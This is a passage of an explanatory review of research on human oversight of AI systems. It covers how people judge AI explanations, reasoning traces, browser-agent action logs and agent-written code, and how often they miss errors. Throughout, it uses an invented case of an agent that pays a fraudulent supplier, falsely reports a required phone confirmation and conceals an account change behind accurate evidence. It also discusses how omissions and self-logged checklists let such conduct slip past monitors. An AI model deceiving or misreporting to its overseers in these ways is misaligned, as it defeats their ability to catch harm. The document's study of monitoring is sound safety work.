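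Another group saw two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but their overall accuracy was only 64.9%. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers suspect that some raters ignored it.

Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem here, although it had with the mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But with the same bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted raters. Raters may have to do new research to find out what the AI's argument left out, while maze participants can find the mistake by tracing a line.

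Practice didn't prevent overreliance either. In a later round with more experienced raters, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 74.1%. Quotes no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The raters had apparently become good enough that seeing the AI's conclusions did more harm than good.

The choice of sentences makes these displays look worse than they might elsewhere. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unassisted people 75.1%, so agreeing with the AI would usually have been sensible. A monitor whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes is in a different position.

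### Can the reader check the claim?

Reviews of this research do not show that explanations generally help or hurt. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used novices. They list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved people's reliance, and report that explanations based on examples or on the features behind a prediction had no effect. They do not calculate an average effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) carried out a larger meta-analysis of people working with AI. Jain and colleagues cite it for the finding that such teams often do worse than the person or the AI alone, but this finding does not show whether explanations help.

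An average would be hard to interpret anyway, because it would combine explanations as different as a route through a maze and a paragraph of persuasive prose. The results make more sense if what matters is whether the material lets people check the claim independently. People given a maze route could compare it with the walls. Kim and colleagues' participants could open the sources, and Jain and colleagues' raters could read verbatim quotes from web pages. The LSAT arguments and Theta's paragraphs mostly gave people more reasons to believe the answer.

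Independent checking also has to be easy, as the written maze directions show, and people have to do it. Someone who already has a persuasive conclusion may see no need to check. In both Kim's and Jain's studies, people with checkable evidence caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they also received its explanation or reasoning. A sensible display for a monitor would therefore show selected evidence first and hide the AI's conclusion until the monitor has made a judgment, though neither study tested that order.

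In the session with the fraudulent supplier, the agent's summary mentioned a "required confirmation". A longer explanation of why confirmation matters would make the summary more convincing without making it easier to check. A link to the company's phone records would let the monitor see in a minute that nobody had called. The agent wrote its reasoning trace but not those records, and the trace might contain a confession or just a more detailed excuse.

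Checking claims is still not enough to catch harm. Participants in these experiments knew which answer or sentence to check. An agent trying to hide a fraud could supply accurate evidence for all 38 payments, such as invoices and bank receipts, without mentioning that it had changed an account number, so every claim the monitor checked would be true.

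## Reading a model's reasoning trace to judge its answer

Most of the explanations that misled people argued for an answer the AI had already given. A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, and the trace often includes false starts, doubts and rechecks, which might reveal a mistake that a polished explanation would hide. But a trace can also be so long that readers miss the mistake, or seem so careful that they stop looking for one.

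Researchers have tested this with maths and science problems and with moral judgments. The readers were looking for wrong answers or flawed steps, not for harmful behaviour by an AI.

### One answer in five displays

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. They gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace, had answered the problems. Each participant judged eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

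The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

The paper gives the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers that people caught. With the full trace, for example, people accepted 76.0% of the right answers, and 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right. They therefore accepted 76.0 × 42.1 ÷ 57.9 = 55.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 44.7%. The table shows the same calculation for every display, along with d′ and c.

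| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The trace raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.6, so it contained useful information and people used some of it. It also raised c, meaning people became more willing to accept any answer. For wrong answers the two changes almost cancelled out, so people missed about as many as before. The whole improvement came from rejecting right answers much less often. A monitor whose job is to catch mistakes would have read several hundred words of algebra per answer without catching more mistakes.

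Arguments for and against the answer produced a similar d′ without raising c. People who saw these arguments caught slightly more wrong answers and accepted more right ones.

These differences are very uncertain. Each rate for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and all five rates lie between 42% and 53%. The rise in d′ with the full trace is only about 1.5 standard errors. The clearest change is the drop in the share of right answers rejected, from 39% to 24%, which is about 2.3 standard errors. These error estimates understate the uncertainty a little, because they treat the judgments as independent although each person made several.

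### Two meanings of false trust

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust. They define it as

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

By this measure, the group that saw only the answer did worst, with false trust of 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for the full trace and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. In a footnote, the researchers attribute the 47.3% to people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the answer alone. That is probably true, but it means the other displays helped.

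The results better support a narrower claim, that people accepted more answers after reading either the full trace or the one-sided explanation. They accepted 57% of answers when they saw the answer alone, 65% with the full trace and 66% with the one-sided explanation. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept noticeably more wrong answers, 58% compared with 53%, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

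This experiment suggests that reading a trace can improve people's overall judgment without helping them catch more errors. It doesn't show that reading a trace makes them worse at catching errors.

### Arguments on both sides

A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against R1's answer. It worked from the question and the answer, without being told whether the answer was right. In one example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. Arguing against the answer, DeepSeek V3 listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result or getting a sign wrong, but didn't find any of them in R1's work. A careful reader could take such a weak objection as a sign that the answer was right, much as the judges in the stick game became more doubtful when a contestant had only weak evidence to show.

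This display allowed up to 500 words, twice the limit for the one-sided explanation, yet people caught more wrong answers with it. The purpose of the extra text seems to have mattered more than its length.

Two-sided arguments did not improve accuracy in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The raters in that study could look things up and were already right about two thirds of the time. The science participants had little other information, which may be why the arguments helped them more.

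The results for problems that people found familiar are consistent with this. When participants thought they might be able to solve a problem given more time, they were 64% accurate with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were 62% accurate with two-sided arguments, 64% with the full trace and 80% with the answer alone. They had written down their own answer before seeing R1's, so the additional material may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. But few participants claimed to know an answer, and those who did may have differed between displays, so this is only weak evidence that context could harm experts more than novices.

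If wrong answers were rare, a two-sided display would also add many more false alarms than catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people react as they did in the experiment. With the full trace, they would catch 22 wrong answers and reject 228 right ones. With the two-sided display, they would catch 27 wrong answers and reject 307 right ones. Five more catches might justify 79 more false alarms if each miss allowed a serious harm, but probably not if each miss left a wrong answer in someone's homework.

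### Traces that people found helpful

After judging each answer, participants also rated whether the accompanying text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 56.5% of the time. But DeepSeek V3 had written the one-sided explanation afterwards to argue for R1's answer, without seeing R1's reasoning.

People accepted 87% of answers when they found the model's reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. By my calculation from the published percentages, they rejected about 16% of wrong answers after a trace they found helpful and 78% after one they found unhelpful. They also rejected fewer right answers after a trace they found helpful (11% compared with 47%), so much of the difference comes from a greater willingness to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

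The ratings may partly reflect the judgments, because participants rated each trace after deciding whether the answer was correct. Someone who had just rejected an answer had good reason to call its trace unhelpful. Still, a monitor who feels that a trace has made everything clear should not take that as evidence that the answer is right.

Raw traces are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people each rate one of four kinds of text, shown with the same five questions and answers. People rated whether they could follow every step without confusion on a five-point scale. They gave R1's raw traces 3.46, summaries of those traces 4.54, and short traces that a program had built from the relevant facts 4.84. They also rated the raw traces as more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65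 vs. 2.87) and more frustrating (4.58 vs. 2.04).

Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether any of these texts helped people find mistakes. In the experiment with science problems, the summary did not help people find them. People rejected 48% of wrong answers with the summary and 45% with the full trace, and d′ was lower with the summary, though chance could explain both differences. If overload had been the main obstacle, cutting the trace to 250 words should have helped. It may have failed to help because a summary can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

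### Missing steps

Readers have particular trouble with reasoning that leaves something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using pictures and short descriptions of social situations. An AI model reasoned step by step about whether the conduct in each situation was morally acceptable. The researchers checked that the reasoning was sound, then planted a single error in most of the examples. They removed a step that the conclusion depended on, reversed a claim so that it contradicted another, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description.

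Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The final verdict matched the human annotators' verdict in half of the examples and was the opposite in the other half.

| Planted error | Flagged overall | d′ | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 15.5% | n/a | 4% | 27% |
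| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

The values of d′ come from the overall rates. People were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to the other errors.

Park and colleagues think this is because a reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but has to infer that something is missing. Readers may also assume that the writer skipped a step because it was too obvious to mention. Sometimes they are right, and the researchers accept that some participants may have seen a planted omission as reasonable brevity. Missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

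This matters for harmful behaviour because an agent can hide what it has done without writing anything false. Suppose the trace in the session with the fraudulent supplier had contained only "The supplier has a new account, so I'll complete the form and save it." Nothing in that line is contradictory or invented. To notice the missing phone call, a monitor would have to know the company's rule about phoning suppliers, which is in the full transcript but not in the trace. More context would make the harm easier to detect here, provided the monitor connected the rule to the trace.

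Telling readers to look for missing steps might help, but it could also produce many false alarms. When the researchers gave this instruction to an AI model, its detection rate for missing steps rose to 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound examples. They did not test the instruction on people.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

People were much more likely to flag errors when the verdict was wrong, even in sound reasoning. The criterion for flagging missing steps fell from about 1.1 when the verdict was right to 0.3 when it was wrong, and the criterion for contradictions fell from 0.8 to −0.2. Sensitivity, the ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, did not improve, and by these rough figures it was somewhat lower.

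Some of the extra flags may have been justified. Reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict has arguably gone wrong somewhere, even if every step looks sound, and some participants may have counted the verdict itself as the error. But participants also missed many more real errors when the verdict was right, including 45% of the contradictions.

People who agreed more with the verdict also tended to be more willing to trust the system (correlation 0.82). Those who overlooked a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who flagged the error gave it 1.99. When the error was a missing step, 27.5% of readers overlooked it and also reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for contradictions or invented details.

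Park and colleagues do not conclude that agreement makes people pay less attention, since participants decided for themselves how much they agreed. The verdicts are better evidence because the researchers chose them. Park and colleagues suggest looking more closely at the reasoning when a person and a model disagree. A monitor who did this would still miss many cases, because harmful behaviour can come with a result the monitor has no reason to dispute. The agent that paid the fraudster also paid 37 other suppliers correctly and reported that the work was finished, which is the result the monitor wanted.

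Confident wording also reduced flagging. The researchers added words such as "definitely" to some examples and "might" to others. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures appear to include sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people more reluctant to flag anything without making them worse at spotting errors. Confident wording had no clear effect on agreement or reported trust.

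In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a 2026 experiment on fact-checking with AI, signs of certainty in the AI's reasoning made people trust it more and take its advice more often, while signs of uncertainty had the opposite effect. The way the reasoning was displayed, for example after a delay or only on request, made no significant difference. Designers who hope to prevent overreliance by hiding a trace behind a button should therefore test whether this works.

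### The formats people prefer

A company could reorganise a trace instead of shortening or hiding it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 participants, using arithmetic, factual and logic problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reasoning in every format, and the researchers planted one error in some of the examples. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say there wasn't one.

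| Format | People who preferred it | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Simple step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Best of several attempts, by majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

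Finding the faulty step is a stricter test than detecting an error, since someone can sense an error but blame the wrong step. People found the faulty step most often in the simple trace, where they also raised the fewest false alarms. The format with a plan was the most popular, but people found its faulty step only 57.1% of the time.

Lim and colleagues conclude that participants' preferences didn't match their performance. Participants performed better with the simple trace than with the plan, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, yet 13 preferred the plan and 11 the simple trace. Participants did recognise the simple trace's advantage, since 16 said it made errors easiest to detect, more than chose any other format.

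The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence. The best format's rate of 7.7% would match 2 false alarms in 26 judgments, and the worst format's 20.8% would match 5 in 24, so the gap may come down to three judgments. The formats also differed in the errors they contained. On the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller questions and the template, so people who saw those formats had an extra kind of error to find.

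Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that structuring a solution helped people locate errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, they gave 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. The interactive formats showed the problem and its key numbers beside the solution, with matching colours, and let students move through the steps. Students located the faulty step 66.1% of the time in plain text and 85.2% of the time in the best interactive format, a diagram of connected steps. They also preferred the interactive formats.

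Nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90% on detection. That is higher than the average for any format, which makes the detection scores hard to interpret. Locating the faulty step is a better test, because a student can't do it just by marking every solution wrong.

Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and rearranged it so that students could easily compare each step with the problem. Lim and colleagues instead used a different prompt for each format, so GPT-5 wrote different text, with extra material such as plans and templates. Putting each claim next to the facts it depends on seems to help more than adding material about the approach.

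### How much a flawed step proves

An answer can be correct even when its trace contains a flaw. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports tests of language models on maths problems whose reasoning a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces.

This limits how much a monitor can learn from a flaw. Even if every wrong answer had an invalid trace, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.316, or about 3.2. If one answer in 20 is wrong, finding a flaw would raise the probability that the answer is wrong from 5% to at most 14%. A monitor who rejected every answer with a flawed trace would raise many false alarms, even if they judged every trace correctly.

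Readers also struggle to tell which parts of a trace affected the rest. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from traces and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They then showed 80 people four of the earlier sentences and asked which one, if deleted, would change the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

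In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence that affected it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Readers would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints, but deleting that one made no difference. The test is rather harsh, because the model could still find the length in the original question. But the result suggests that people who read a trace as an explanation of why the model did something will often get the reason wrong.

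A monitor can sometimes detect harm without knowing what caused the model's behaviour. In the invented session, the line where the agent admits the false confirmation may or may not have caused it to tick the box, but the line is still strong evidence that nobody phoned the supplier. The monitor can confirm this from the phone records without knowing how the model works.

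## Checking the action log of an agent that uses a web browser

An action log is easier to check than a model's reasoning, which a reader can seldom compare with anything outside it. If a log entry records that an agent put three items in a shopping basket, a screenshot may show how many are there. The log of a failed task also often contains evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found that in 72% of them, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

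Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people do better. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with AI agents. Participants looked for mistakes, not harmful behaviour.

### What people missed in the full log

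Magentic-UI's log showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots linked to the text. Participants could also watch the browser live, change the plan or take over. In the first study, they ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

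One of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of the ten recipe lists and ten of the twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

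Overload probably explains some of these misses. Participants were following three tasks at once, and nine of the 12 found the material too wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. But one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the pizza order, and believed it, although the basket held only two. This error fits persuasion better than overload, because a false log entry reassured the participant. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents' work, warns that an agent's summary may not reflect what it did, so people can verify it only by going back to the actual execution. In the pizza order, even the detailed log was wrong, and only the browser showed what was in the basket.

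Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. Either persuasion or dilution could explain this. To tell which, the researchers would have had to show some people the same warning sign without the rest of the log.

The ten wrong aquarium answers include mistakes that people noticed but could not fix, so not all ten are failures of detection. No group worked with a shorter log, so the study does not show that the full log made detection worse.

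### A sensible plan with a mistake inside it

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A paragraph justified the answer, with citations linking its claims to screenshots. A checklist listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. The full log was available alongside all three.

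Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, or could say they had too little information to tell. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer | Times people consulted the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes | 4 |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes | 2 |
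| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes | 8 |

Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Often it was, but the agent could still have carried out a step badly. One task was to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up reviews for each hike, but not whether it read them correctly. A flowchart can still reveal a missing step, and one participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

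If agents plan sensibly in most runs, whether or not the runs go well, a sensible plan is almost no evidence about whether the agent made mistakes in carrying it out. People still treat it as evidence. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an older agent, based on GPT-3.5, on simulated everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. Among the 127 participants who could not edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the good ones. They therefore showed almost no ability to tell flawed plans from good ones (d′ of about 0) and a strong tendency to trust both (criterion of about 1.1).

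That result slightly understates how well people did. Participants judged whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. The agent completed one of the flawed plans correctly about three quarters of the time, so participants who trusted a flawed plan were sometimes right about the outcome. The agent also failed to carry out one of the good plans correctly in most attempts.

Hiding the process caused a different problem. One participant said that an early error makes everything after it suspect, but that this is hard to see when citations put the steps in a different order. Another found the context "very torn apart" in the checklist. People who used the checklist went back to the full log more often and took longer, so the extra checking may have helped them as much as the checklist did. The checklist also showed what the agent had failed to find, which one participant thought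 the other two summaries could not do.

These comments support the view that people accepted wrong answers with the flowchart mainly because they were persuaded. Some were still overloaded, since five participants did not look at every screenshot when several supported the same claim. The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both wrong answers in the citation tasks, but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, the gap between 39% and 65% would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

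No participant worked from the full log alone, so it is unclear whether any of the summaries was better than the log. On average, participants liked the original Magentic-UI display least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, they chose the original most often.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study compared a near-copy of the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to the log. Clicking on a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had found too little information, and a red cross meant it had found something that contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer and could look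 things up on the web.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary, and J is a number just below 1 that corrects for small samples. When people recognised a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J was about 0.97, so

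g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
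| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With only 12 people, the intervals are very wide. The new display might save a lot of time or add a little. It might make people much more accurate or moderately less accurate, so the study does not show that accuracy stayed the same. The interval for people's confidence only just excludes zero, and it was one of several comparisons.

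The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because false alarms fell from two to none. Even if we treat every judgment as independent, the true difference in miss rates could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

The change in confidence could still matter, because a supervisor could use monitors' doubts to choose which accepted answers to check again. That would have worked only with the old display, where monitors were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new display, their confidence was about the same in both cases (4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones).

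This result supports the persuasion explanation, and the researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had based the ticks on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met also got a green tick. In the invented session with the fraudulent supplier, the checklist might show a green tick beside "Supplier phoned before account change" because the agent had ticked that box.

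The links apparently didn't help people catch more errors, as they should have if overload had been the only problem, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit. Participants could also redo the tasks themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. There was little sign of a shift in criterion, since people accepted 33 of 48 answers with the old display and 35 with the new one.

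People also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants checked calculations or similar details with clear answers, and participants often missed an error elsewhere, much like the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) who ran tests that could not expose the defect.

Better displays have produced clearer gains when people knew what to look for. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They were right 93% of the time with a redesigned log and 80% with a standard one. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 76% to 95%, on multiple-choice questions about a coding agent's steps and errors. These results suggest that a cluttered log causes overload and that a clearer layout reduces it. But participants knew from the questions where to look, as in the experiments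 on AI advice.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying harm. Dark patterns are designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data, that push people into choices against their own interests. The researchers built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video, each with one dark pattern that could make users lose money, privacy or control.

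The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised an agent on the other eight. To keep the agent's behaviour constant, the researchers used recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Participants could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. They did not know that the study was about manipulation.

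On average, participants avoided about 72% of the dark patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance rose in ten, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two.

Much of this success was due to Operator. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided those 11 about 98% of the time. The five it had asked about are a better test of human oversight.

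| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected by default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to share personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary registration presented as required | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised or played down | 20% | 33% |

Across these five, people avoided 54% of the dark patterns when supervising and 33% when working alone. Oversight seems to have reduced harm, but nearly half of these manipulations still succeeded. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, and the second part of the study had no unsupervised agent for comparison. That part also compared supervising with doing the task, rather than comparing logs of different lengths.

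The improvement may partly reflect a lower threshold for stopping the agent. Participants often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they had not recognised. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how often the same caution would have interrupted harmless tasks.

### Looking only where the agent looked

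Supervising also narrowed people's attention to the path the agent had chosen, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Four participants said they looked only at the product the agent selected, and two others inspected only the tab it had opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the interviews are better evidence that supervising narrowed participants' attention. They support a form of overload in which the agent's activity draws attention away from the rest of the page, even if the total amount of information is modest.

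The two panels added to participants' mental effort. Eight described switching between them, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Tang and colleagues think this guesswork left people with less attention for the manipulative page. A short explanation might have helped, although it could also have persuaded people that a bad choice was sensible. The researchers recommend showing the agent's reasons and actions on the web page itself, but they did not test this.

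An action log could narrow a monitor's attention in the same way, because it records only what the agent did. In the supplier session, the agent opened the email, the invoice and the account form. A monitor who retraced those steps would not check the company's phone records, because the agent had not opened them.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, many of the same researchers later compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method affected how often participants encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. Plan-based methods reduced the number of problematic actions but did not improve people's ability to stop them to the same degree. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that a risky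 moment needed their judgment.

People may recognise such moments more easily if they take part in each decision. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people worked with an agent that let them intervene at every step, and they caught errors that the researchers believe a later review would have missed. For the supplier payments, a company could have the agent stop before it changes an account number. Operator's pauses suggest that stopping alone would not be enough, so the request for approval should also link to the phone records.

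## Programmers who missed silent defects in an agent's code

People checking browser agents followed long logs, sometimes for three tasks at once, while the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* checked one short Python function at a time and moved on when they were satisfied with it. The programmers still missed more than half of the mistakes that nothing on the screen pointed out. The researchers had planted these mistakes, which were coding errors and not attempts by an agent to cause harm.

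### Faulty code that passed its checks

Each programmer did six tasks with an AI agent that wrote code directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the list of requirements and question the agent. Before handing in a function, they had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass. They could not see the checks, but were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

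The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but didn't make the checks fail. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did the other three.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how often programmers would miss other defects.

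A pass was good evidence that code had no blatant defect, but it could not distinguish correct code from silently defective code, because both passed every time. Correct, silently defective and blatantly defective code appeared equally often, so a pass raised the chance that the code was correct from a third to a half. Participants did not know these proportions, but they knew the checks were limited. One still said of the checks and test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

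### From a general check to a revealing test

The researchers traced how far each participant got in checking the code. In the billing task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too, so if a member paid €50 and got it all back, it would have given a balance of €50 instead of zero.

Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily have exposed the defect. Testing a cancelled charge would have been more relevant, but the code handled cancelled charges correctly. Participants needed to test a refund or read the code closely to find the defect. Anyone who tested a refund then had to realise that €50 was wrong and correct the code.

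The table shows how all 71 silent-defect tasks ended.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
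| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Participants did more than the required minimum of checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most failures were not due to a complete lack of checking. The largest group checked the code without asking what specifically might be wrong with it. When participants produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

The five who misread the evidence show that a monitor may not understand a revealing detail even when it is on the screen. The four who recognised a defect but failed to fix it would have succeeded as monitors, who only have to flag a problem. Counting them, participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%. The numbers at each stage are approximate, because two researchers who independently classified a sample of participants' messages and tests agreed on only 75% of them.

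Some participants relied on the agent to check its own code. One asked it to write tests and then ran them, which can work if the person understands what the tests cover. But an agent that has misunderstood how refunds work could easily repeat the mistake in its tests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an observational study of ten experienced developers, found that the groups that most often asked an agent to check its work spent the least time testing that work themselves.

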